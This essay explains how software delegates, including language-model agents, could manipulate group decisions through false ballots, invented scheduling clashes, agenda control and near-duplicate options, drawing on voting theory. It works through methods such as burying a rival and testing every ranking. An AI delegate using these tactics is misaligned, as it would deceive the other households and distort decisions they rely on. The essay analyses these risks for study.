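# How software agents that negotiate for people could manipulate group decisions

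## How a group decision passes through software delegates

A software delegate is a program that negotiates, proposes or votes on behalf of a person, the principal. Researchers have built such programs since the early 1990s. The first ones arranged meetings among colleagues, and more recent ones are built on large language models. When the delegates of several people make a decision that binds them all, the outcome depends both on what the principals want and on what the delegates propose, leave out, claim and vote for. Voting theory distinguishes two ways of distorting such an outcome. Manipulation means casting a ballot that misstates the voter's preferences to get a result the voter likes better than the one a truthful ballot would produce. Control means changing the result by changing which options or voters take part, or the order of votes.

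### The stages of a delegated decision

Suppose three households, the Bakers, the Coles and the Dunns, are planning a holiday together, and each has its own delegate. Each household first tells its delegate what it likes, what it can pay and when it is free. Mistakes at this stage, such as a delegate treating a spending limit as a target, affect the result even when no one has tried to manipulate it. A household can also deliberately distort what it tells its delegate, for instance by claiming to hate cities when it doesn't.

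The delegates then name places, such as a house on the coast, a cabin in the mountains, a cottage by a lake and a flat in a city. The alternatives that can still win when the group votes form the option set. The party that decides what goes to the vote is the proposer, who holds what political scientists call agenda power. A delegate exercises a mild form of control by not mentioning a place the others would have liked. Ephrati and Rosenschein (1991) warned in *The Clarke Tax as a Consensus Mechanism Among Automated Agents* that the choice of candidates can greatly change the result even when every agent's goals stay fixed. In their design, a generator builds the candidates from the goals that the agents declare, keeping each largest set of goals that can all hold together. An agent has no reason to declare extra goals, because they may eliminate a compromise that would have served it. If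 the generator also cuts the list to the single best candidate, an agent does have a reason to declare extra goals. In their example, about stacking blocks, one agent does this and its favourite arrangement is selected automatically, without any need for a vote.

Next, some options drop out because of price, distance or dates. *Agent-based Meeting Scheduling* (Jennings and Jackson, 1995) shows how much this step can matter. In its design, the host's agent announces a meeting, its length and a time window. Each invitee's agent replies with a list of possible times and a rating for each. The host's agent keeps only the times that appear on every list, averages their ratings, and proposes the best one if it clears a threshold set by the host. The invitees' agents then confirm or refuse. An agent can in effect veto a time by leaving it off its list, and because each calendar stays on its owner's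 machine, the others cannot tell whether the owner was busy.

Most forms of bargaining over the remaining options are unobjectionable. The Dunns' delegate may offer to accept the cabin this year in return for the city next year, or point out that the coast is cheaper in June. A true argument that changes what another household wants is persuasion, not manipulation or control. Two parties can also make a deal that narrows a third party's choices without any falsehood. In the three-player trading game in *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), every completed trade changes the two traders' stocks and so shrinks or expands the set of trades open to the third player. The players trade in pairs and have no common vote, so the game bears on group choice only by analogy.

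The delegates then vote. If they can't agree, the default applies, which here means that each household goes away on its own. An option that leaves every household better off than the default is a mutual gain. The default gives a delegate two more ways to manipulate the decision. It can exaggerate how good a holiday its household would have alone, so that the others concede more to keep that household in the group. This is deception, even though the delegate casts no false ballot and doesn't change the set of options. Or the delegate can stall until someone else has taken the coast house, which is control by delay.

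### The voting rules, and one holiday worked through

A voting rule turns ballots into a winner. Under plurality, each voter names one option and the option with the most votes wins. Under Borda's rule, named after an eighteenth-century pioneer of the field (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Social Choice Theory*), voters rank all the options and each option earns points by rank. With four options, a first place earns three points and a last place none. Under approval voting, each voter ticks any number of options and the option with the most ticks wins. Majority rule adopts what more than half of the voters support, and is simplest when they vote yes or no on one proposal or choose between two. Unanimity adopts an option only if every voter accepts it, which gives each voter a veto and makes the default more likely.

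Suppose that the households use Borda's rule and that the first three rows below give their true rankings in points.

| | Coast | Mountains | Lake | City |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakers | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Coles | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Dunns | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Total, sincere ballots | **7** | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Total, if the Coles' ballot reads mountains, lake, city, coast | 5 | **6** | 3 | 4 |
| Total, sincere ballots without the coast (2, 1 or 0 points each) | – | **5** | 2 | 2 |

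If every delegate votes sincerely, the group goes to the coast. The Coles prefer the mountains, and if their delegate can predict the other two ballots, it can manipulate the vote by ranking the coast last, so that the mountains win by six points to five. The delegate can also get this result with a truthful ballot, by announcing before the vote that the Coles have a wedding in the only week when the coast house is free. If there is no wedding, the delegate has used a false claim to exercise control.

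In this example, the invented wedding works under more voting rules than a false ballot does. With the coast ruled out, the mountains also win a plurality vote, by two households to one. A false ballot fails in a majority vote between the coast and the mountains, because the Bakers and the Dunns outvote the Coles however the Coles' delegate votes. A rule is strategy-proof if no voter can ever gain by casting a false ballot. Majority rule between two options is strategy-proof, but the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that when three or more options can win, the only strategy-proof rules are those under which one voter dictates the outcome.

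Under approval voting, a voter can have more than one sincere ballot. *Strategic Voting Behavior in Doodle Polls* (Zou, Meir and Parkes, 2015) takes the usual definition from earlier theory: a ballot is sincere if the voter prefers every ticked option to every unticked one. The Coles could tick the mountains alone, or the mountains and the coast, and be sincere either way. Their delegate can therefore choose between these ballots tactically without misrepresenting the Coles' preferences.

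### Invented clashes and hard bargaining

A real clash and an invented one affect the group's options in the same way and look alike from outside, but the group needs to hear about real clashes. A delegate may also bargain hard without saying anything false. It can keep its spending limit private, open with a demand it expects to soften, or refuse any deal worse than the default. It crosses a line when it makes a false claim, which matters most when the claim determines whether an option can win at all.

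Ephrati, Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1994), in *A Non-manipulable Meeting Scheduling System*, give an example of this in which three users assign points to morning, midday and evening slots. The first user values the slots at 7, 4 and 0, the second at 0, 4 and 0, and the third at 0, 0 and 5. Midday wins with 8 points. If the first user reports 7, 0 and 0 instead, midday falls to 4 and morning wins with 7. Strictly, this is manipulation, because midday stays on the list and could still have won. Declaring midday unavailable would have been control. Ephrati and colleagues treat undervaluing a slot and blocking it as variants of one deception, and compare the situation to a game of chicken in which each user stays rigid and counts on the others to give way. If many users do this, the group may find no time to meet.

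Their remedy for false reports is the Clarke tax, a charge equal to the loss that a voter's report causes the others by changing the outcome. In the example, an honest morning person gets a midday meeting worth 4 points and is taxed 1, for a net gain of 3. The false report secures the morning slot, worth 7, but is taxed 5, for a net gain of 2. Honesty therefore gives the larger gain, and the proof covers any reports the others might make. The tax does not stop users from inventing clashes. To prevent that, Ephrati and colleagues had to forbid users any influence over which slots count as feasible, which works inside a firm that keeps everyone's calendar but not for three households with no such overseer. In a variant with more privacy, the scheduling system issues signed, unforgeable receipts for the slots it has filled, but honesty is then guaranteed to be a user's best course only if the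 others are honest too.

Nobody has a reliable measure of how often people invent clashes, because a poll records only the availability they report. Zou and colleagues analysed more than 340,000 polls that Americans set up in the summer of 2011 on Doodle, a website where people mark the times they can attend. Respondents marked 53 per cent of slots as possible when they could see earlier answers and 39 per cent when they could not. The extra ticks went to very popular slots and to very unpopular ones. Zou and colleagues suggest that people ticked the unpopular slots to appear cooperative at little risk. A software delegate may not try to appear cooperative unless its builder or principal makes it do so.

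### Three arrangements

In the holiday example, each household has its own delegate, which answers only to that household. A single agent could instead serve the whole group. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent's task as choosing the action with the highest weighted sum of benefits to its users, subject to rules about who outranks whom and who may see what. Someone outside the agent has to set the weights. A shared agent leaves no rival delegate to cast a false ballot, but the households can still give it false accounts. The agent also becomes the proposer and perhaps the vote counter.

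A shared agent can also distort a decision through incompetence, without anyone manipulating it. Yang and colleagues tested 26 language models on tasks that included scheduling a meeting among simulated users, who revealed their constraints piece by piece. The models had trouble noticing which information was missing, and some settled on a time prematurely. In a group planning a holiday, the household that answers last could lose its say this way.

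Separate delegates may also run on the same model, as they would if all three households subscribed to the same service. Each delegate would have its own principal and instructions, but they would share habits of reasoning and possibly the same blind spots. Zhu and colleagues gave every player in their experiment access to help from one model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Results from that setting may not apply to groups whose delegates come from different companies, and results about one agent serving several people may not apply to either kind of group.

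### From meeting schedulers to language-model agents

The early work came out of distributed artificial intelligence, a field that at first studied programs built by one designer to solve a shared problem. A second branch, multi-agent systems, studied programs that different people had written for different purposes. Researchers had mostly used negotiation to bring programs to agreement. In 1991, Ephrati and Rosenschein proposed that agents vote instead, arguing that negotiation mainly serves to reveal preferences and that a well-designed vote could reveal them directly. By the mid-1990s, there were two approaches to scheduling meetings. One used point systems with a tax to discourage lying. The other used negotiation, as in Jennings and Jackson's scheduler, which has no safeguard against an agent that misreports its user's diary.

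Ephrati and Rosenschein (1996) wrote in *Deriving consensus in multiagent systems* that whoever sets up a shared environment can fix the rules of an encounter but not the design of the agents that enter it, and that each builder will design an agent to suit the rules. Singh (2003) described RCal, a system whose agents negotiated with one another for office workers until they found a meeting time that met every attendee's constraints.

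These programs handled a narrow kind of choice. A scheduling agent of the 1990s could compare time slots and send messages in a fixed format, and it could use only the tricks that somebody had programmed. Language-model agents accept instructions in ordinary prose, and they can propose options nobody had listed and argue for them. They can also invent a false excuse, such as the fictitious wedding, which a person would have had to make up in 1995. As Zhu and colleagues note, the major AI companies now sell agents that act without asking for approval at each step.

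### What software might change

People have long sent others to bargain for them, and lawyers, union officials and estate agents can all bluff. Several features of software could make the old problems with delegates worse, though this is a concern rather than a finding.

The most obvious difference is that delegates reduce the effort of manipulation. Working out which false ballot would help takes time, and few households would spend an evening on it to get the cabin they want. A delegate with a fair guess at the other ballots could try every possible ranking in an instant. Delegates also negotiate quickly. They may trade dozens of offers and drop several options before any principal looks at the exchange, and by then they may already have ruled out the house on the coast.

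If the Coles' delegate runs on the same model as the others and can guess their instructions, it could rehearse the vote against copies of them. Human negotiators have no close equivalent. A delegate that has dealt with the same households for years may also hold a log of every option they accepted or refused, which could improve its guess. Accuracy matters because the Coles' false ballot in the table works only if the forecast is right. If the Bakers had ranked the city second, behind the coast, the same ballot would have made the city win, which is the Coles' least preferred result. The same log could also expose a delegate that falsely claims every summer that its household has a wedding.

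## What theory proves about false ballots

The Coles' delegate can get them a better result under Borda's rule by casting a false ballot. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that almost every voting rule lets some voter gain this way in some situation.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The theorem applies to rules that take a ranking of the options from every voter and pick a single winner. Suppose the rule doesn't use chance, voters may have any preferences, and at least three options can win. Then either one voter is a dictator, who always gets their favourite among the possible winners, or for some combination of preferences, a voter does better with a false ballot than with a sincere one.

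The result fails if any of these conditions is missing. With only two possible winners, majority rule gives nobody a reason to lie. A rule that always sends the group to the coast is also strategy-proof, because no ballot has any effect. Dictatorship is strategy-proof too, because if the Bakers alone decide, they gain nothing by lying and nobody else's ballot counts. If everyone knows beforehand that certain rankings cannot occur, a strategy-proof rule may exist for the remaining rankings.

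The theorem requires a single winner, so it does not cover rules that can end in a tie. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, argued that it makes no sense to ask whether such a rule is manipulable until someone specifies how to break ties. The theorem applies if ties are broken by a fixed order, but a rule that breaks them by coin toss mixes voting with chance and needs a separate theorem.

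In 1973 Gibbard derived the result from a broader one about game forms, which are games without the players' valuations of the outcomes. Apart from trivial cases, no game form guarantees every player a move that is best whatever the others do, so switching from rankings to ticks or points does not help. Under approval voting, the Coles have more than one sincere ballot, and the best one for them depends on what the other households tick. The broader result also covers a bargaining protocol in which delegates exchange offers, as long as their moves alone determine the outcome and at least three outcomes are possible.

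The theorem shows only that some voter could gain from a false ballot at some combination of preferences. A rule counts as manipulable whether voters could exploit it most of the time or at only one combination in a billion. The theorem also doesn't show that anyone could find the profitable ballot. *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, a 2016 handbook chapter by Conitzer and Walsh, describes later work on how often manipulation is possible. The strongest result it reports, by Mossel and Rácz, concerns rules that differ substantially from every non-manipulable rule. If voters' rankings are random, the chance that someone can manipulate such a rule shrinks only gradually as the numbers of voters and options grow. Real preferences are not random, as Conitzer and Walsh point out, so the result does not give a rate for any actual group.

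### A Borda vote in which everyone can lie

Suppose three voters rank four options, and an option gets 3 points for each first place, 2 for each second, 1 for each third and 0 for each fourth. Voter 1 ranks the options x, y, z, w, from best to worst. Voters 2 and 3 rank them y, x, z, w.

| Ballots | x | y | z | w | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three sincere | 7 | **8** | 3 | 0 | y |
| Voter 1 reports x, z, w, y | **7** | 6 | 4 | 1 | x |
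| Voter 1 reports x, z, w, y and voter 2 reports y, z, w, x | 5 | **6** | 5 | 2 | y |
| Voter 1 reports x, z, w, y and voters 2 and 3 report y, z, w, x | 3 | **6** | **6** | 3 | y and z tie |

Voter 1 cannot raise x any higher, because the sincere ballot already ranks x first. Instead, voter 1 gains by moving x's strongest rival from second place to last, a tactic known as burying. If voters 2 and 3 both bury x in return, the scores of x and y fall enough for z to tie for first with six points. If the tie-break favours z, it wins even though all three voters rank it third, below both x and y.

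According to *In Praise of Manipulation* (Dowding and van Hees, 2006), a successful manipulator must know its own preferences, those of all the other voters, and how the rule works. Under Borda's rule, it can succeed with slightly less information. Voter 1 needs only the point totals from the other two ballots, on which y leads x by six to four. A sincere ballot gives x one point more than y, and the false one gives it three more. As long as z and w stay out of contention, the false ballot can change the result only if y's lead on the other ballots is between one and three points. A delegate that can tell that the lead is in that range doesn't need the full rankings.

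However, a forecast of voters' preferences may not predict their ballots. Once voters 2 and 3 expect voter 1 to bury y, one of them should bury x instead of voting sincerely. A single such ballot is enough for y to win. If each relies on the other to cast it, x wins, and if both bury x carelessly, z may win.

Game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of ballots from which no single voter can profitably depart. Sincere voting is not an equilibrium here, because voter 1 gains by voting differently. If voter 2 buries x and the others vote sincerely, y wins by eight points to five and no voter can do better alone, so this is an equilibrium. There are many others, some of them absurd. If ties go to w and the three ballots read w, x, y, z; w, y, z, x; and w, z, x, y, then w wins although all three voters like it least, and none of them can change the result alone.

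Conitzer and Walsh describe two ways to narrow the possibilities. One is to assume that voters slightly prefer to tell the truth when a lie would make no difference. In experiments with plurality voting, this assumption greatly reduced the number of equilibria. A builder could give a delegate such a preference. The other is to have the voters vote in turn, each seeing the earlier ballots. If they also know one another's strict preferences, only one option can win when everyone plans ahead. In the example, that option is y, the same as under sincere voting, whatever order the three vote in. Under some rules, however, sequential voting leads to plainly bad outcomes for certain preferences. In simulations with random preferences, the outcomes looked better than those worst cases.

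### Several voters acting together

Voters 2 and 3 want the same thing, and if they can talk, they can avoid the tie. Both could answer voter 1's false ballot by reporting y, w, z, x. Then y wins with six points to five for w, four for z and three for x. This ballot is also what Slinko and White called safe, as Conitzer and Walsh explain. One member of a coalition proposes a ballot, and each of the others either copies it or votes sincerely. The proposal is safe if it never makes the outcome worse, however many copy it. The ballot y, z, w, x is not safe, because it makes y win if one voter casts it but could let z win if both do.

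Whether a plan is safe still depends on the forecast. Voter 1 could have buried y just as well by reporting x, w, z, y. The plan that was safe before would then tie w with y at six points, even though all three voters actually rank w last.

In a large electorate, a lone voter can seldom change the result, so the size of the coalition matters. Conitzer and Walsh report a threshold for that size, which holds for a very wide class of rules under some assumptions about how votes are distributed. If the coalition grows more slowly than the square root of the number of voters, its chance of being able to change the result falls towards zero, and if it grows faster, the chance rises towards certainty. For 10,000 voters, the square root is 100. The threshold describes what happens as electorates grow, so it gives no figure for three households, where one voter is a third of the electorate.

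### Computational difficulty as a defence

In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick suggested that manipulation might not matter if nobody could work out how to do it. They asked how hard it is for one voter who knows all the other ballots to find a ballot that makes a chosen option win. They found that it is easy for many rules, including plurality and Borda. In Conitzer and Walsh's description of the method, the voter puts the chosen option first and fills each later place with any option that can go there without overtaking the chosen one. If at some point no option fits, no ballot can make the chosen option win.

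In the example, voter 1 puts x first, which gives x seven points. Putting y second would give y eight, so the voter puts z second instead, which gives z four. Putting y third would tie it with x, so the voter puts w third and y last. The resulting ballot is x, z, w, y, as shown in the table.

For other rules, the problem is NP-hard, which means that any method that always finds the answer will sometimes take time that grows extremely fast with the size of the election, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved the problem NP-hard for a variant of Copeland's rule. Copeland's rule scores an option by its head-to-head wins, and the variant scores it by the Copeland scores of the options it beats. The step-by-step method fails for the variant because rearranging the bottom of a ballot can change the score of the option at the top. Bartholdi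 and Orlin soon proved the same hardness result for the single transferable vote, or instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places and passes its ballots to their next choices.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and later researchers found that the hard cases are rare. Conitzer and Walsh cite an algorithm for the single transferable vote that often found a manipulation quickly, even with hundreds of options. In other tests, which used weighted votes under a rule that elects the option with the fewest last places, it was easy to find a manipulation or prove that none existed, except in rather artificial deadlocked elections. Coalitions can also get around worst-case hardness. Finding a joint manipulation of Borda's rule is NP-hard even for two voters, but a simple procedure finds one that needs at most one more manipulator than the minimum.

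Computational difficulty gives a small group little protection against manipulation, because the hardness results for ordinary unweighted votes assume that the number of options keeps growing. A delegate with a forecast of the other ballots can try all 24 rankings of four options, or all 120 rankings of five. In the example, two of the 24 rankings make x the outright winner. A computer can also easily check the 7,260 combinations available to two delegates working together on five options. Designers can make a rule harder to manipulate by adding a knockout round or combining two rules, but neither change increases the number of possible ballots. Weighted votes, such as those of shareholders, can create hard cases with only three options, because a coalition may have to split its weight almost evenly between two rivals. Those cases also assume that the size of the coalition keeps growing.

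In *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) show that the theoretical ranking of rules means little in small elections. They built 600 elections with five voters and three to five options to test language models, but they report no results from models. In half of the elections, one designated voter could gain from a false ballot, and a program found every profitable ballot by trying them all. In those elections, a random ballot succeeded 12.81 per cent of the time under Borda's rule and 29.93 per cent under instant-runoff voting. Instant-runoff voting was therefore easier to exploit by luck, even though it is NP-hard to manipulate. The researchers fixed the share of manipulable elections in advance, so their figures do not show how often opportunities arise. The designated voter also knows every other ballot, which a delegate in a real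 group would have to predict.

Conitzer and Walsh mention cases in which a manipulable procedure does at least as well as any truthful one, and strictly better if the participants cannot compute their best lie. Software agents that can compute it would remove that extra benefit.

### Rules that avoid the problem, and what they cost

#### Median voting

Preferences are single-peaked when the options lie along a line and each voter has a favourite and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. The group can then choose the median, or middle, favourite. If the three households want to spend £800, £1,000 and £1,500 on a holiday, the median is £1,000. If the last household claims to want £3,000, the median doesn't change, and if it claims to want £700, the median falls to £800, which is worse for it. No household can gain by lying, and with an odd number of voters the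 median beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote.

The four destinations in the holiday example have no natural order, but the households' rankings happen to be single-peaked if the options are ordered city, coast, mountains, lake. The favourites are the city, the coast and the mountains, so the coast wins, and the Coles cannot make the mountains win instead. But if a fourth household ranked the lake first, then the city, the coast and the mountains, no ordering would make all four rankings single-peaked. Conitzer and Walsh note that a group cannot solve this problem by rejecting ballots that do not fit the order, because that only forces honest voters to misreport.

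#### The Clarke tax

The Clarke tax, which charges a voter for the loss that its report causes the others, avoids the theorem by adding payments to the vote, but the group must not keep the money. In an example from Ephrati and Rosenschein, three agents tell the truth and nobody owes any tax. If the first agent exaggerates its dislike of the winning outcome, a different outcome wins. The first agent values the new outcome one unit less, and the other two each owe two units of tax. If the three shared the tax equally, the first agent would receive four thirds of a unit, for a net gain of a third of a unit. Ephrati and Rosenschein therefore propose paying the tax to agents outside the voting group. The group loses whatever it pays. The total tax generally falls as the number of voters grows, but this does little for a group of three. The follow-up paper, *Distributed consensus mechanisms for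 self-interested heterogeneous agents*, adds that participants cannot keep their preferences private and that the scheme needs a central vote counter.

The guarantee also covers only voters who act alone. Suppose two households each value the coast at 1 and a third values the mountains at 10. If all three report honestly, everyone goes to the mountains. If the first two each claim to value the coast at 20, the coast wins by 40 to 10. It would still win by 20 to 10 without either one of their reports, so neither household has changed the result alone and neither pays any tax.

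A delegate may also fail to act honestly even when honesty is its best strategy. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026), one language model bid its exact valuation in all 30 trials of a strategy-proof auction, while another did so in only 3.3 per cent, though its bids were usually close. An auction is not a group vote, but both depend on participants recognising that honesty is in their interest.

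#### Random rules

The group could put all the ballots in a hat, draw one and adopt its first choice. Nobody gains by lying, since a ballot matters only if it is drawn. The group could also draw two options at random and hold a majority vote between them. Gibbard proved in 1977 that, when voters submit rankings without ties, every strategy-proof rule involving chance is a lottery over rules in which either only one voter can affect the result or only two fixed options can win. He considered such rules "grossly defective" as ways for a community to decide.

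The two examples show why. If the three households draw a ballot, the city wins a third of the time, although the Bakers and the Coles both rank it last. The coast wins no more often, although every household ranks it first or second. If the voters in the Borda example draw two options instead, they draw z and w one time in six and must adopt z, although they all prefer both x and y to it. With three or more options, lotteries over dictators are the only strategy-proof rules that never adopt an option everyone ranks below another.

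### The dispute over whether manipulation does harm

Theorists mostly assume that a manipulable rule is defective. In computational work "manipulation" is a technical term, and Conitzer and Walsh acknowledge that strategic voting need not be manipulative in the everyday sense. They still list several harms it can cause. A widely liked option can lose because nobody expects it to win, and the group then never learns how popular it was. Well-informed voters cast more effective ballots than others. Everyone also spends effort on tactics, although all would be better off if nobody did.

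Dowding and van Hees argue that manipulation should not worry supporters of democracy. To answer the charge that it is dishonest, they cite the American presidential election of 2000, in which some supporters of Ralph Nader voted for Al Gore to keep George W. Bush out. In their view, those voters chose the best option within reach and were no more dishonest than someone who buys beer because champagne is too expensive. They call manipulation sincere when voters help an option win by putting that same option first. They prove that under plurality voting, any group that can manipulate the result can do so sincerely.

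The proof does not extend to Borda's rule. Voter 1 in the example already puts x first on a sincere ballot and gains only by burying y, which means falsely ranking it last. The Coles bury the coast in the same way. Whether a false ballot is dishonest in Dowding and van Hees's sense therefore depends partly on the voting rule, and their defence on grounds of sincerity does not cover burying.

Dowding and van Hees also answer five objections from Satterthwaite's doctoral thesis: manipulation rewards skill unequally, wastes effort, encourages people to hide their preferences, obscures politicians' voting records and makes results unpredictable. They reply that most of these are really complaints about unequal information. To vote tactically, a voter has to understand the rule and find out what others want, and they consider both good for democracy. They add that deception is possible under strategy-proof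 rules too. In a two-candidate race, supporters of the weaker candidate can pretend that the stronger one is certain to win, so that the stronger one's supporters stay at home. They regard unpredictability as perhaps the strongest objection and accept that manipulation may be very harmful in some cases.

Their argument is about citizens, and the main benefit it identifies is what citizens learn by trying to influence a vote. Delegates reduce that benefit. If the Coles' delegate works out the false ballot by testing 24 rankings, the Coles may not learn why the Bakers prefer the coast, or even that their own ballot was false. The complaint about wasted effort is also weaker when the calculation takes almost no effort. The complaint about unequal skill remains, because a household whose delegate forecasts better would have an advantage that the others could not remove by taking more interest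 in one another.

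## What theory proves about control of the options and the voters

In a majority vote between two options, a voter never gains by casting a false ballot. But someone has to decide which two options the group compares and who may vote, and a delegate that makes those decisions can often pick the winner even when everyone votes sincerely.

### A cycle among three delegates

Suppose delegates A, B and C must choose one of three options, x, y and z. A ranks them x, y, z from best to worst, B ranks them y, z, x, and C ranks them z, x, y. A and C prefer x to y, A and B prefer y to z, and B and C prefer z to x, so each option beats one rival by two votes to one and loses to the other by the same margin. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats each of the others head to head, and this group has none.

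Removing any one option breaks the cycle. Without z, x beats y, which helps A. Without x, y beats z, which helps B. Without y, z beats x, which helps C. Each delegate gets its favourite by removing the option it likes least. This tactic is hard to spot because a delegate that objects to its principal's worst option may only be passing on the principal's dislike.

Open nomination lets any delegate add any option to the list. This stops A from deleting z simply by leaving it out, because C puts it back. But the full list of three options has no majority winner, so the group still needs a procedure for choosing one, and whoever sets the order of the votes gains the power that A had.

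### The order of votes

Many legislatures use the amendment procedure, in which they vote on two options and then put the winner against the next one. Yang (2025), in *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners*, names the United States, the United Kingdom, Finland and Switzerland among the countries that use it. With three options, there are three possible orders.

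| Order of votes | Winner if all vote sincerely | Winner if all look ahead | Delegate whose first vote changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| y against z, then the winner against x | x | z | B |
| x against z, then the winner against y | y | x | C |
| x against y, then the winner against z | z | y | A |

In the first order, sincere delegates choose y over z and then x over y, so x wins, which is B's worst result. If B foresees this, it can vote for z in the first round, even though it prefers y, and z then beats y and then x. In the second order, sincere voting leads to y, C's worst result. If C foresees this, it votes for x in the first round, and x beats z and then y.

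The best agenda for a delegate therefore depends on how well the others predict. If A sets the order and B votes sincerely, A should put x last, because x, its favourite, then wins. If B looks ahead, the same order elects z, A's worst option. Putting y last is safer, because A gets x if C looks ahead and y, its second choice, if C doesn't. If A values y exactly halfway between x and z, and thinks B and C have the same probability of looking ahead, putting x last is better only if that probability is below one third.

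### Adding and deleting options or voters

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick began the formal study of control in 1992. They imagined a chair who runs the election, knows every voter's ranking and wants a particular option to be the only winner. The chair can add or delete options or voters, or split either group into preliminary rounds. *Anyone but Him* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 2005) extended the analysis to approval voting and to a chair who only wants to stop a particular option.

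In the table below, "immune" means the chair can never succeed by that method. "Easy" means a fast procedure always finds a successful change if there is one. "Hard" means the chair can sometimes succeed, but working out whether it can in a given election is NP-hard. Condorcet voting elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise elects nobody.

| What the chair does | Plurality | Condorcet voting | Approval voting |
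|---|---|---|---|
| Adds options to make one win | hard | immune | immune |
| Adds options to stop one | hard | easy | easy |
| Deletes options to make one win | hard | easy | easy |
| Deletes options to stop one | hard | immune | immune |
| Adds or deletes voters to make one win | easy | hard | hard |
| Adds or deletes voters to stop one | easy | easy | easy |

Under Condorcet's rule, a new option gives a losing option one more rival to beat, so it can't turn that loser into a winner. Approval voting is also immune, because a new option doesn't change how many ticks the old ones receive, as long as voters judge each option by a fixed standard. If a household instead ticks whatever is better than the average of the list, the immunity no longer holds, since a terrible new option lowers the average and may give an old option an extra tick.

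None of the three rules is safe against every method. *Solving Hard Control Problems in Voting Systems via Integer Programming* (2014) reports similarly mixed results for other rules. The maximin rule, which scores each option by its worst head-to-head result, is easy to control by deleting options and hard to control by deleting voters. Under Bucklin's rule, which counts first places and then adds lower places until some option has a majority, the only easy form of control is deleting voters to stop an option from winning. According to *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (Chavrimootoo, Clingerman and colleagues, 2026), researchers now recognise 44 standard types of control, although seven pairs of these are the same problem under every rule.

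As with false ballots, the "hard" entries give a small group little protection, so immunity matters much more than hardness for delegates. Ten options have only 1,024 subsets, or 512 if the chair must keep a favourite on the list, and a program could run a vote on each almost instantly. Twelve voters have 4,096 subsets. An ordinary computer could even check all 3,628,800 orderings of ten options.

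Choosing an agenda procedure also involves a trade-off. Under the successive procedure, which Germany, Denmark and several other European countries use, the group takes the options in order and adopts the first one that a majority prefers to everything still to come. In one of Yang's examples, an option that beats each of its three rivals head to head still loses if it comes first, because two voters each prefer a different rival to it and so no majority prefers it to all three. If it comes last, it wins. If some order makes an option win under the amendment procedure, some order also makes it win under the successive procedure, so the successive procedure is more exposed to a chair who sets the order. But making an option win by adding or deleting others is easy under the amendment procedure and hard, in the worst case, under the successive one.

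### Withholding an option

A delegate can also get a better result by keeping its own favourite off the list of options. Under the third agenda in the table, where x meets y and the winner meets z, delegates who look ahead elect y, C's last choice. If C withdraws z, its first choice, only x and y remain, and C's second choice, x, wins by two votes to one.

Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (1998), in *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures*, use this example to introduce a general theorem. They call a voting procedure candidate stable if removing one losing option from the full list never changes the winner. They also require unanimity, which means an option wins if every voter ranks it first among those on the list. With three or more potential options and no restriction on preferences, only a dictatorship satisfies both conditions. The proof begins with cases where all voters have the same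 three options at the top. In these cases, a procedure that meets both conditions must choose as if it followed a single group ranking, and Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem implies that this ranking must match one voter's. Dutta and colleagues then show that the same voter decides in every other case.

Withholding an option can also leave the group with a result that everyone likes less than the withheld option. Suppose the cycle gains a fourth option, w, so that A ranks the options w, x, y, z; B ranks them y, z, w, x; and C ranks them z, w, x, y. Suppose also that x meets z, the winner meets y, and any new option joins at the end. Without w, delegates who look ahead elect x, as before. With w on the list, they can see that w would beat x or y in the final round but lose to z. B and C prefer z to w, so they vote for z throughout, and z wins. That is A's worst result, so A does better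 by not mentioning w, its favourite. The group then elects x, although all three prefer w. If the list were fixed, foresighted voters using this procedure would never elect an option that everyone ranks below another one on the list. The rankings come from an example that the political scientist Jeff Banks gave to Dutta and colleagues.

If the delegates were voting sincerely, A should propose w, because w would win. A's decision to share a good idea therefore depends on how it expects the others to vote. B and C would both gain from nominating w, since they prefer z to x, but open nomination helps only if one of them knows about it.

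Some restrictions on preferences avoid the problem. *Necessary President in Elections with Parties* (2026) describes a result by Markus Brill and Vincent Conitzer about candidates who decide strategically whether to stand. If preferences are single-peaked, voters are truthful, and no group of candidates can gain by changing its decisions together, a broad class of rules elects the Condorcet winner.

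Stable Voting instead builds the effect of removing options into the voting rule itself. It looks for an option that would win if one of its rivals were removed, starting with the option that has the largest margin over the removed rival. The theorem of Dutta and colleagues still applies, because the rule is not a dictatorship and it respects unanimous preferences. The rule is also slow to compute. Dickey, Psomas and Terzoglou (2026), in *Stable Voting is PSPACE-Complete*, prove that finding the winner belongs to a class of problems thought to be harder than the NP-complete ones, and they report a practical limit of about 25 to 30 options. That is enough for planning a family holiday, but delegates that generate options automatically could exceed it within minutes.

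### Near-duplicate options

A delegate can add an option solely to affect another option's chances. Suppose twelve delegates vote by plurality. Five rank x first, four rank y first and three rank z first, so x wins. One of y's supporters then proposes a near-copy of x, and two of x's five supporters switch to it. That leaves x with three votes, and y wins with four. Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*, use these numbers to illustrate the danger of clones, which are options that every voter ranks together, with no other option between them. They observe that near-duplicates are especially easy to make when a group votes on drafts of a text, and a language-model delegate can write a new draft in seconds.

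Copies can also help the original. In the three-delegate cycle, Borda's rule gives every option three points. Suppose A proposes a slightly worse version of x that everyone ranks directly below x. Now x has six points, z has five, y has four and the copy has three. The copy cannot win, but x gains one point over another option on each ballot that ranks that option below the copy.

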